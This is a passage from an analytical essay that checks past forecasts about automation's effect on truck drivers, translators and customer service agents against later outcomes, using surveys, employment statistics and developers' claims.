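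Aurora, the developer that has got furthest on US highways, planned to launch in 2024, then moved the date to spring 2025 and met it. Its first forecast was wrong by months and Ron's was wrong by years, but Aurora was predicting its own product launch, and only a short time ahead. Many of its competitors never launched. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups, so judging developers by Aurora alone would make their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

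### Uber's million trucks

The best-known number from a developer was more an assumption than a forecast. In February 2018, Uber published a model of the trucking labour market in which 25%, 50% or 70% of trucks drove themselves by 2028, or between about 500,000 and 1.5 million vehicles. Alden Woodrow, who led the product, called these adoption rates intentionally aggressive. According to Route Fifty's *Could Self-Driving Trucks Be Good for Truckers?* (2018), Uber chose them to see what would happen to jobs if the technology succeeded, and was not predicting them. Some readers took them as predictions. The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim* reported that Uber had estimated there would be about a million self-driving trucks on the road in 2028.

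Uber claimed that if driverless trucks spread quickly, driving jobs would still grow. In its model, driverless trucks cover the highway miles between "transfer hubs" near cities, and human drivers take the trailers to and from local addresses. Driverless trucks could run for two-thirds of the day or more, compared with about a third for trucks with human drivers, so long-distance freight would become much cheaper. Customers would then ship more of it, and every extra load would need a local driver at each end. In one simulation, a million driverless trucks created a need for 1.4 million more local drivers, according to Conversable Economist's *Could Driverless Trucks Create More Trucking Jobs?* (2018). Reason's *Driverless Trucks Will Be Great for Consumers, Safety, and Truck Drivers* gives Uber's net gain as 400,000 driving jobs. If both figures come from the same scenario, about a million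 long-haul jobs would disappear.

This is the scale effect again, and it would have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that a load takes ten hours of a driver's time, eight on the highway and two at the ends. Automating the highway leaves two hours, so the number of loads would have to grow fivefold to keep drivers equally busy. With an even split between highway and local work, it would have to double. Local work includes waiting and unloading as well as driving, which helps Uber's case, but cheaper freight alone seems unlikely to double the amount Americans ship.

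Uber's one unconditional employment forecast was its baseline, which projected that trucking would gain 766,000 jobs by 2028 without any self-driving trucks. According to BLS figures, heavy truck driving gained only about 160,000 jobs between 2008 and 2018. Uber may have counted a wider group of jobs, but its baseline still looks far too high. The high baseline also made Uber's analysis more reassuring, since any losses would come out of a much larger workforce.

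Most of the alarming numbers came from sources other than Uber, which had an obvious reason to reassure people because it needed trucking companies, regulators and drivers to cooperate. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Uber* (2018), a trade report, presented the model as a possible answer to the driver shortage.

### Estimates by economists, consultants and sociologists

Goldman Sachs predicted that truckers would lose 25,000 jobs a month as self-driving trucks rolled out. McKinsey said 1.5 million trucking jobs could be lost in ten years. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, said in 2017 that driverless trucks could directly displace two million American and European truckers by 2030. According to Reason, that figure came from the more "disruptive" scenarios.

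Goldman's figure applies only once adoption of driverless trucks is well under way, and the other two describe only what could happen. The forecasters didn't state how likely the rollout was, so these claims are not useful as forecasts and nobody can be held to them.

Researchers who looked more closely at what truckers do arrived at much smaller numbers. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that autonomous trucks could replace as many as 294,000 long-distance drivers, according to the summary of his report in Urbanism Next's *Driverless?*. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco put about 456,000 jobs at the highest risk, mostly in long-haul work. If there are about two million heavy-truck drivers, these estimates equal 15% and 23% of the occupation. Both leave out local driving, and Gittleman and Monaco also say that loading, log-keeping,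 customer service and safety inspections are hard to automate.

Viscelli gave no date, so his number describes exposure to automation and can't be checked as an employment forecast. He also expected changes in the mix of jobs to matter more than changes in the total. He thought that without new policy, automation would remove well-paid and middling jobs and create poor ones in local hauling, which already pays less and has some of the worst labour abuses. In *Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*, Viscelli (2020) objected to the debate over how many truckers would lose their jobs, arguing that policy will help decide the answer.

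Some third parties were optimistic about drivers' jobs. Researchers led by Michigan State University concluded in 2018 that automated vehicles would "largely support truck drivers instead of replacing them" over the next decade. That looks right with two years to go, although there are too few driverless trucks to have supported or replaced many drivers. The American Center for Mobility, which promotes automated vehicles, commissioned the study, so The Truth About Cars dismissed it along with Uber's study.

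### What drivers told researchers

The best survey evidence is in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* (Shoag, Strain and Veuger, 2021), which surveyed drivers in the RAND American Truck Driver Panel about automation and retraining. Fifteen percent were very worried about driverless vehicles and another 29% were somewhat worried. As with the radiologists, worry isn't a forecast, but the answers to two other questions came closer. Fifty-six percent expected driverless vehicles to become the dominant vehicles on the road within 50 years, and about 24% expected "a lot fewer" trucking jobs within ten years.

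The sample is small and unusual. Interviewers approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at three truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas and recruited 506. Of these, 123 later answered at least part of an online survey, about one in ten of the drivers approached, and 96 finished it. Two interviewers at the Texas stop lost their jobs for falsifying data, and the team then recruited more drivers there. The interviews probably took place in the summer of 2018. The paper gives the year as 2019, but most of the weekdays it lists fit 2018, and the team inspected the sites in May and June of that year. The ten-year forecast therefore probably runs to 2028.

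The survey's strangest finding is that many of the drivers who were most concerned about automation planned to invest more in trucking. Shoag and colleagues counted drivers as "very concerned" if they were very worried, expected driverless vehicles to outnumber human drivers within ten years, or expected a sharp fall in trucking jobs. About 29% met at least one condition. The researchers then looked at who was seeking new endorsements, which are additions to a commercial licence that let a driver haul, for example, hazardous materials. Their regression implies these shares:

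| Share seeking new endorsements | Thinks a community college course costs $600 or more | Thinks it costs less than $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Not very concerned | 10.5% | 20.0% |
| Very concerned | 42.1% | 11.8% |

Concern about automation was associated with more investment only among drivers who thought retraining was expensive. Most of these drivers were wrong about the cost, because grants bring the average net cost of a course close to zero.

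Shoag and colleagues explain this as an arms race. Imagine two drivers in a shrinking trade with work for only one of them. The job is worth 3 and an endorsement costs 1. If only one driver has the endorsement, that driver gets the job, and otherwise they have equal chances. The first driver's expected payoffs are:

| First driver's choice | Second driver invests | Second driver doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
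| Invests | 0.5 | 2 |
| Doesn't invest | 0 | 1.5 |

Each driver does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up with 0.5 each. They would have had 1.5 each if neither had invested. If leaving for college looked cheap enough, one of them would do that instead.

The researchers also applied the argument to real earnings. They calculate that a 35-year-old who stays in trucking can expect future earnings worth $718,700 today, compared with $461,700 in other work without a degree and $580,800 with an associate's degree. If half of all trucking jobs vanished, staying would be a 50–50 gamble worth about $590,200, or $585,200 after paying $5,000 for endorsements. That is only $4,400 more than the associate's degree would be worth if college were free, so a driver who disliked risk even slightly should choose college. The researchers call the exercise illustrative, and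 it is better evidence that the choice is close than that trucking is the better option.

The evidence for the explanation is also thin. Only about 36 drivers were very concerned, and they are split between two cells of the first table. Causation may also run the other way, because a driver who doesn't intend to go to college has little reason to find out what it costs. When Shoag and colleagues looked only at drivers who expected trucking jobs to fall rapidly, they found that those drivers were 41 percentage points less likely to plan to stay in trucking.

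Competition among drivers for jobs is a good reason not to infer their forecasts from their behaviour. A driver who buys a truck or adds a licence endorsement may look confident about the future of trucking, but could equally expect half the jobs to disappear and want to keep one of those that remain.

### What drivers said to one another

Orii, Tosca and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions on the Future of Automation in r/Truckers*, collected 915 comments about automation posted to a Reddit forum for truckers between March 2017 and November 2020. In 85 comments, the writers thought automation would come eventually but not for a long time, and some said at least 30 years. In another 26, they expected it soon, which could mean anything under 20 years, and in 16 they pointed to automated trucks already in use. Only nine comments were positive about automation.

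These numbers describe comments rather than people, so a few frequent posters could have written many of them. Forum members are anonymous, and some are merely interested in trucking. Members also meant different things by automation, from automatic braking to trucks with no one in the cab, so their disagreements about dates are hard to interpret.

A few comments were specific enough to check. One writer expected automation to reach local drivers in San Francisco and New York first, and expected the government to require a driver on board for another 30 to 50 years. Both predictions were wrong, since driverless freight started on Texas highways within about eight years. Another writer thought long highway drives were "just a few years away" from automation and city driving wouldn't be automated, which is close to what has happened so far. A third predicted widespread automation in 8 to 12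 years, between 2025 and 2032, and could still be right.

The forum's members asked how a driverless truck would find an address that GPS gets wrong, put on snow chains, cross a mountain pass in winter or unload when the customer couldn't. They also worried about unmarked county roads, hackers, the price of the trucks and who would pay after a crash.

British drivers raised similar problems. For *Sociotechnical expectations of vehicle automation in the UK trucking sector*, Hopkins and Schwanen (2023) interviewed 61 people in and around the freight business between late 2016 and early 2018, including 17 truck drivers and 10 people from freight companies. Most wouldn't give a date. One 56-year-old manager expected large changes, but not in his lifetime. Interviewees widely agreed, however, that automation would come first and most easily on motorways and that city deliveries would be much harder.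 One driver, whose truck had lost all power the week before his interview for no reason the mechanic could find, wondered what a driverless truck would have done.

The clearest disagreement was about platooning, in which several trucks drive close together under partly automated control to save fuel. A regional government official expected pairs of trucks from the same company to start "buddying up". Drivers found this funny, because they struggled to meet colleagues even for a tea break. They also asked who would be insured for what. A British trial that ended in 2022 found platooning as safe as adaptive cruise control if the risks at junctions were managed, but likely to save only a little more fuel, so the doubters were right that the benefits were small. The trial didn't test whether companies could coordinate their schedules, so the drivers' objection remains untested.

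### Lobbyists and unions

People who speak for the industry made bolder forecasts than the drivers in the surveys. Joe Rajkovacz drove a truck for nearly 30 years before becoming a lobbyist for the Western States Trucking Association. In 2018 he told The Atlantic, in the article Route Fifty reprinted, that he didn't believe we would "ever" see a fully autonomous truck with nobody in it, "at least in the world that's imagined right now". He pointed out that a driver can often fix a truck that breaks down a hundred miles from anywhere, but a truck with nobody in it needs a tow. If we ignore his qualification and treat his forecast as certain, it gets a Brier score of 1, the same as Ron's "much less than five years".

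Doug Bloch, political director of a Teamsters council representing 100,000 members in the western United States, agreed with Uber that transfer hubs were likely and would create some jobs. But he doubted there would be a net increase in jobs, and thought the new ones would be worse and might undercut employers such as UPS that pay well.

In a 2026 lawsuit, the Teamsters warned of job losses. The union speaks for working drivers, so its warning counts as an insider forecast, but it's weak evidence of what drivers believe. A plaintiff usually has to show that it faces harm, so a union that expected few losses would have little reason to sue or to tell the court what it expected. Uber's incentives in 2018 pushed its numbers the other way, toward fewer losses.

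### Driverless trucks on the road

In April 2025, Aurora's trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody behind the wheel, as Cathy Schlangen of the logistics company Uber Freight announced that year. In May, Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software continued to drive. By June 2026, the company had logged 440,000 driverless miles, according to Paxton. If a long-haul driver covers around 100,000 miles a year, that is between four and five years of work for one person.

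In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation of driverless trucks, built on a model from the manufacturer International. The new hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). Roush, which installs the hardware, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas.

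Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026. The Chinese finance site 中财网 reported the target in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), along with the company's second-quarter revenue of $2 million and loss of $270 million. With 200 trucks, Aurora expected revenue to run at about $80 million a year. To reach that at its target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover nearly 200,000 miles a year, roughly the work of two drivers. The deadline is 31 December, so it is too early to say whether Aurora will meet the target.

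Even if Aurora meets its target of 200 trucks, the effect on employment will be tiny. If each truck replaces three drivers, which is generous given the mileage, 200 trucks would replace 600 people, or 0.03% of two million jobs. The 1,000 trucks a year that Roush wants to build would replace 3,000 drivers annually, while the occupation grew by an average of 16,000 jobs a year between 2008 and 2018. Changes in driver numbers over the next couple of years will therefore reflect demand for freight much more than automation. Goldman's figure of 25,000 lost jobs a month would require about 100,000 new driverless trucks a year, a hundred times Roush's target.

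Drivers were right that a truck needs someone to do much more than steer, but developers have avoided many of the other tasks rather than automating them. Aurora chose long highway routes in a state with little snow, and people can still do the loading and local driving. Federal rules also require a driver who stops on a highway to set out warning triangles. A truck with no one aboard can't do that, so the government granted an exemption that allows flashing beacons on the cab instead. State rules can also be an obstacle. California long banned self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads and now allows them only with state permits.

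The closest forecasts on both sides came from people who separated highway driving from the rest of the job, including Otto, Uber, many of the British interviewees and some of the Reddit commenters. Knowing the order of events didn't help them much with the dates, though. Otto was several years too early, and the people who expected the first truck with no one in the cab to take 30 years or more were much too late.

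### Forecasts still to be settled

Several forecasts come due in the next few years:

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak, another developer, will start driverless long-haul service | End of 2026 | On schedule in September, by its own account |
| Aurora will have 200 driverless trucks in service | End of 2026 | Open |
| Ron's "broad deployment" of driverless trucks | March 2027 | Very unlikely, unless a few hundred trucks count as broad |
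| Uber's baseline of 766,000 more trucking jobs | 2028 | Very unlikely |
| "A lot fewer" trucking jobs (24% of the RAND panel) | 2028 | Unlikely, and automation would hardly be the cause |
| Hirschbach, a trucking company, will add 500 Aurora trucks | End of 2028 | Depends on a preliminary agreement from April 2026 |
| Two million truckers displaced in the US and Europe | 2030 | Would need growth far beyond any announced plan |
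| Driverless vehicles dominant on the road (56% of the RAND panel) | About 2068 | Open |

Kodiak's forecast is the next test of how accurately a developer can forecast the near future. In September the company said that its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to run without a driver, was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The remaining 7% may take more than 7% of the total time, because the last items can be the hardest.

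Uber's scenarios for 2028 are no longer plausible. Even the lowest has 500,000 driverless trucks, and the fleet would have to grow fiftyfold in 2027 and fiftyfold again in 2028 to reach that from 200 trucks at the end of 2026. Uber's claim that driverless trucks would create more driving jobs than they destroy applies only to a world with hundreds of thousands of such trucks, so it will remain untested.

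## Translators: forecasts about machine translation since 1954

Machine translation is older than most working translators, whereas driverless trucks are too new to have affected many truckers. Developers first demonstrated machine translation publicly in 1954, and newspapers immediately printed a forecast with a deadline. Since then, developers and translators have each been badly wrong in some decades and right in others.

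### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that turned Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the text, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a very limited system, with 250 dictionary entries, six rules and a little over 60 prepared sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. One rule handled the Russian stem *ugl-*, which the dictionary listed as either "coal" or "angle". A code told the computer to check the ending that followed and choose "angle" before *-a* and "coal" before *-ya*, so it needed no knowledge of coal or geometry. The rules used only neighbouring items, and none of the sentences was a question or a negative. The sentences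 that weren't about chemistry impressed the reporters most, and the team had written codes for them specially for the event.

Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, reportedly forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact". Hutchins warns that the newspapers may not have printed Dostert's exact words. The five-year deadline passed in January 1959, and the forecast failed even on a generous reading. Georgetown started full-scale work in 1956, abandoned the 1954 method within months, and by January 1957 had four groups trying competing approaches.

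Dostert was also an insider, having been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back an enthusiast. He knew the job well and still overrated the machine. He also wanted research money, and Hutchins thinks getting it was probably the more important purpose of the demonstration. The CIA provided the money in 1956. Other research groups disliked the publicity and were years away from demonstrating anything themselves, so we shouldn't take Dostert's forecast as the view of developers in general.

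### Bar-Hillel's box and the ALPAC report

The best-known argument against machine translation came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the field's first full-time researcher, who had organised the conference that changed Dostert's mind. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy called John who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it.

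"Pen" must mean a playpen here, since a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose between them. Nearby letters were enough to choose a translation of *ugl-*, but choosing one for "pen" requires knowing roughly how big boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" of such facts, and that supplying one was "utterly chimerical". He recommended that machines produce rough translations for human editors to finish.

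Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that nobody could give it to a machine. He assumed that people would have to write the facts down, but large language models learn many of them from the text they train on. They normally read "pen" in his example as a playpen. The example is so famous that the models may have read about it, so a better test is a set of similar puzzles, Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a translator into French must know what "it" refers to, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. By 2020, language models were solving about 90% of the original set. Bar-Hillel's forecast of "never" was therefore wrong, but for around half a century it was a better guide than Dostert's forecast of five years.

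By the mid-1960s, disappointing results had led the American funders to appoint a committee, ALPAC. In 1966 the committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and most US funding then ended. One of its main arguments was that people had to edit the output extensively. The committee noted that Georgetown's 1954 output had needed no editing while its later output did, but Hutchins calls the comparison a mistake, because the team had built the 1954 system around its own sample sentences. The 1954 demonstration thus misled the committee as well as the earlier optimists.

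Whether ALPAC's forecast was accurate depends on what "useful" means. The US Air Force was using a system called Systran to read Russian documents by 1970, and the Canadian government began translating weather bulletins by machine in the late 1970s. Machine translation was therefore useful within a few years for rough translations or a narrow range of texts. If "useful" means good enough to replace a translator on ordinary texts, ALPAC was right for decades.

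### Claims of human parity

Free online translation reached the public with Babel Fish in 1997 and Google Translate in 2006. Google's first system was statistical, meaning it chose likely translations by comparing huge numbers of texts available in two languages. In 2016 Google moved to neural translation, in which a neural network processes the whole sentence before translating it. Google's researchers reported about 60% fewer errors than with the old system on simple, isolated sentences.

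In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft went further, claiming in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached parity with human translation. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers did the scoring, one sentence at a time. The claim covered only news translated from Chinese to English.

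Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk published *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators which version conveyed the original more accurately, and showed them either single sentences or whole articles:

| What the translators saw | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
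| Whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The machine's lead on single sentences was small enough to be chance, but the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. Judges who see one sentence at a time can't notice inconsistencies between sentences. A system that translates each sentence separately may, for example, give the same company two names or call a woman "she" in one sentence and "he" in another.

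The choice of texts and judges mattered too. Toral and colleagues pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. Human translators did better than the machine on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators who judged the output also saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

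Better tests have had mixed results. In 2020, judges who saw English-to-Czech news translations in context rated a system by Popel and colleagues as more accurate than a professional agency, though less fluent. A year later, Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark every error in whole documents, and human translations again scored better. Microsoft's claim was therefore true of the test it used but premature for translators' actual work, which is mostly on documents.

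The gap has narrowed since then. At a strategy day in January 2026, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) concluded that AI had progressed "significantly faster than expected" in the previous year, including in Arabic and Chinese. CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) adds that the profession's old message, that AI performs poorly in "non-European languages", is probably out of date for a growing number of them. Professional associations rarely say openly that they underrated the technology.

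At least one of the developers' forecasts has a proper measure. In 2022 the Italian company Translated, which sells translation and builds its own software, published the average time its translators took to correct machine output. It had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to about 2 seconds. The best translators need about 1 second a word to check a colleague's work, and Translated expected correcting machine output to take no longer than that by the end of the decade. A straight line through the two averages reaches 1 second around 2027. But editing time can also fall because translators are rushing, which they have had increasing reason to do.

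### What translators expected

Translators left few dated forecasts before 2022. Bridget Hylak of the American Translators Association told Michigan Public (2024) that the industry had been speculating about AI replacing translators since Google Translate's launch in 2006. Such speculation can't be scored for accuracy, but it shows that translators had long taken the possibility seriously.

The best series of forecasts comes from the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), an annual survey of what freelancers and translation companies expect. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, it received 1,342 replies, 745 of them from independent professionals, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*. About 71% of language companies expected growth, and ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022) has a chapter called "Confidence restored".

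The forecasts in the next rounds of the survey were too optimistic. In early 2024, the 919 freelancers who answered expected, on balance, more work that year, and the companies were even more confident. A year later, ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) reported average scores for 2024 revenue of −0.31 among freelancers and −0.40 among companies, on a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). Half of the companies reported a fall, which averaged 19%. Both groups then lowered their expectations for 2025 to roughly no change.

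This forecast covered their own business only a year ahead, and they still got the direction wrong. Different people answer each year, which could explain part of the gap. But ELIS Research describes missed expectations as a story that "repeats itself", which suggests a lasting bias. The 2025 freelancers were also more hopeful than the companies about the global market, even though 23% of the 654 were considering giving up freelance work.

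Literary translators were gloomier by then. In January 2024 the UK's Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 replies, a response rate of at most about 6%. European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators had already lost work to generative AI. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that 43% of them said it had reduced their income and 77% expected it to do so in future. Publishers Weekly's *London Book Fair 2024 How Will AI Change Life for Literary Translators* (2024) reports that nearly nine in ten of all respondents, who included writers and illustrators, believed it would replace jobs. The questions gave no dates or amounts, but the translators seem to have been right that AI would harm their income.

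Other surveys ask translators whether they plan to stay in the profession, which researchers can at least check later. The UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) reports that two thirds of 381 members expected to stay for at least five years. They answered in 2024, according to *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (2025), so the forecast runs until 2029. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited about 2,750 members of the provincial association to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 finished it. Of the 197 who answered the question about leaving, 29.4% were considering it because of AI, 17.8% were undecided and 52.8% were not considering it.

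In January 2026, CIOL polled its members about the year ahead. *Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports that 42% were pessimistic and nearly a third were optimistic, but doesn't give the sample size. CIOL also quotes the 2026 ELIS report, which describes the industry as moving from "pure production" to a wider range of language services and notes widespread concern.

All of these surveys miss people who have already left the profession, which makes it look more secure than it is. But translators who have lost work may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and we don't know which effect is larger.

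### More translators, but fewer than there might have been

Until about 2020, translators who expected to keep their jobs were right, as the 49.4% growth in the BLS figures for 2008–18 shows. Outside the United States, the OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. According to Marques's summary in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (2023), it found that machine translation had not reduced demand over that period.

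As with radiologists, growth in jobs doesn't rule out an effect of the technology. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Lost in translation*. In the underlying paper, they compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as a phone app. They found that translator employment did worse where interest in Google Translate was higher.

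A simple comparison between areas could mislead because an area with many immigrants, for instance, might have both more people using Google Translate and more demand for interpreters. The economists' result held up when they used an instrumental variable (a factor that affects how much an area uses the app but shouldn't otherwise affect translators' jobs). It also held up in placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where the app should make no difference.

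Frey estimates that about 28,000 translator jobs never appeared between 2010 and 2023 that otherwise would have. This would be a large effect, since the whole occupation had about 76,000 jobs in 2018. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a small rise in Google Translate use was associated with a 0.71% drop in job growth.

The figure of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect. A translator in Denver can work for a client in Boston, so Google Translate use in Denver is a poor measure of the competition that translator faces. This would tend to hide a real effect. But the national total of 28,000 is too high if some of the work lost in one area moved to another.

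If the estimate is even roughly right, translators in the 2010s were right that their numbers would grow, and those who said machines were taking translators' work were also right, although the employment figures made that seem false.

The number of US translators has since started to fall. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, reports a marked drop over five years and says that translators' share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. If total employment has grown by 5% since that peak, the number of translators is down by about 16%. Falling that much every five years would mean a 29% drop in a decade, which few occupations have had.

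The same newsletter dates the slowdown to around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth up to 2018. This may be partly because its data cover only employees, whereas the BLS projections also count the self-employed. Many translators are freelancers, so this difference matters a great deal. The freelance market has also weakened, with the number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces falling by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

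Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25% by 2030, according to Bowker and Rodrigues. This forecast deserves more weight than most because the Bureau can make it come true.

### Pay and post-editing

Translators' pay weakened long before the number of jobs did. Their pay relative to the US average peaked around 2010 and is now consistently below average for the first time, according to the Financial Times. The blog Chemjobber (2023) noted a decade of stagnant wages for translators in a post about *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. Lee points out that translators had already been competing with neural networks for more than five years. A translator who predicted in 2012 that there would be plenty of jobs in 2020 was therefore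 right, but could still have been disappointed by the pay.

In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, cited by Bowker and Rodrigues, 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work, so many translators had noticed these problems by then. Forecasts from the early 2010s about pay are scarce, so it would be unfair to say that translators as a group forecast pay wrongly. The public argument was mostly about whether machines would replace translators, and a forecaster can answer that correctly without considering pay.

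The mechanism is a shift to post-editing, in which a machine translates the text first and a person corrects it. Agencies expect this to be faster and pay less for it. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said agencies had cut rates per word by about half, which means working twice as fast to earn the same.

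Whether that is possible depends on how good the machine's draft is and how carefully the translator checks it. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, finds thorough checking "two or three times harder" than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once. Several of the 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that the tools were encroaching on the human work of verification. Translators are the ones harmed by the change, but they also know better than most people how long checking takes.

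Lower rates also make Translated's forecast harder to interpret. If translators respond to a pay cut by spending less time on each word, the average editing time falls even if the software hasn't improved. To rule this out, someone would have to check that the finished translations were still as good.

Post-editing spread quickly. In the French survey, 57% of respondents refused it, and it made up about 20% of the business of those who accepted it. By the 2025 ELIS, both freelancers and companies were using machine translation in more than half of their professional translation work. British translators reported in 2024 that post-editing averaged only 23.5% of their work, but translators can also use machine translation when the client isn't paying for post-editing.

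Bar-Hillel had the best forecast of what the work would become, since in 1960 he recommended a partnership between a machine and an editor. Dostert's forecast was the worst, because he claimed in 1955 that his experiment had shown no need for human editing. Seventy years later, though, his claim is starting to come true for some texts. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to skip the human editor because they are satisfied with the raw output.

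Low pay may also drive experienced translators out of the occupation, reducing employment without any layoffs even while agencies still want to hire. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry and of a talent shortage in subtitling, where poorly paid post-editing is common. A forecaster who considered only whether machines could do the whole job would miss this decline.

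### Literary, legal and spoken work

Many translators expected specialised work to be safer. Legal translation has some protection, because mistakes are expensive and some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off a document. Chemjobber quotes Lee describing a "robust market" for this work in 2023. But the translator whose agencies had halved their rates works on legal texts as well as financial and academic ones. Requiring human sign-off keeps translators involved but doesn't guarantee their former rates.

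Literary translation has no such rule, and the Society of Authors survey suggests that it wasn't safe even in early 2024. However, Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 ELIS found more business in entertainment, arts and culture, a category that includes much besides books.

Interpreting, which is translation of speech, has held up better so far. Hebblethwaite quotes a CIOL member whose translation work had been down for some time while interpreting "remained constant". ELIS Research cites outside reports that companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual work were thriving in 2025. This is surprising given the complaints from subtitlers, though a company can thrive while paying its freelancers less.

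CIOL maintains that AI is "a long way from being ready" for interpreting, especially in public services and other high-stakes settings. This may be right, and mistakes in a hospital or courtroom are hard to correct afterwards. But CIOL represents interpreters and gave no date, and it had just conceded that its profession's message about non-European languages was becoming outdated.

The difference between written and spoken work also affects how we score the employment forecasts, because US statistics count interpreters and translators as one occupation. Growth in interpreting can therefore hide a decline in written translation. Some of the growth before 2018 may have come from interpreters whom Google Translate hardly affected. If so, translators who expected their own numbers to keep growing were less accurate than they appear from the total, and written translation may have shrunk more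 than the total has since its peak.

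## Customer service agents: forecasts by vendors, managers and call centre staff

Forecasts about customer service often have deadlines only a few years away, so many have already come due. They come from agents, from the vendors who develop chatbots and voice bots, and from the managers who buy the software and decide how many agents to keep. A manager who forecasts job cuts can make the forecast come true by cutting the jobs, but then has to deal with the calls the software can't handle.

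### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, produced the best-known forecast. It predicted that by 2020 customers would "manage 85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human" (quoted by Digital Leadership Associates). Marketing articles repeated the claim for years. Bailey came across it in a post by the software company HubSpot and traced it to a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011.

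The 2011 forecast was about a customer's relationship with a company, which includes more than requests for help. Someone who opens a banking app fifty times and phones the bank once has handled 98% of those contacts alone, and by that measure the forecast may well have come true. But most people who repeated it were writing about customer service, where it almost certainly failed. Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of customer service interactions worldwide had needed a human in 2014, and that share would have had to fall to 15% by 2020 for the forecast to be correct.

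US employment figures make such a fall hard to believe. According to BLS, American companies employed 2,212,820 customer service representatives in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*) and 2,833,250 in May 2020, an increase of 28%. If the human share had been 60% in 2011 too and had dropped to 15% by 2020, the total number of requests would have had to grow about fivefold to keep 28% more agents equally busy.

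Gartner forecast in 2015 that only a third of interactions would still need a human by 2017, which meant nearly halving the share in about two years. No independent worldwide count exists to check this against. Gartner also predicted that internet-connected devices would start 5% of service cases by 2018, up from 0.02% in 2014, a 250-fold rise. Gartner (2023) still presented this as something new, and expected smart products to make 100 million service requests by 2024 and such "machine customers" to account for 20% of incoming contacts by 2026.

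According to Information Age's *Will virtual customer assistants dominate customer service by 2020?*, Gartner expected 25% of service operations to use chatbots or virtual assistants by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. A company whose chatbot answers only ten questions would count towards the 25%, so the forecast could come true with almost no effect on agents' work.

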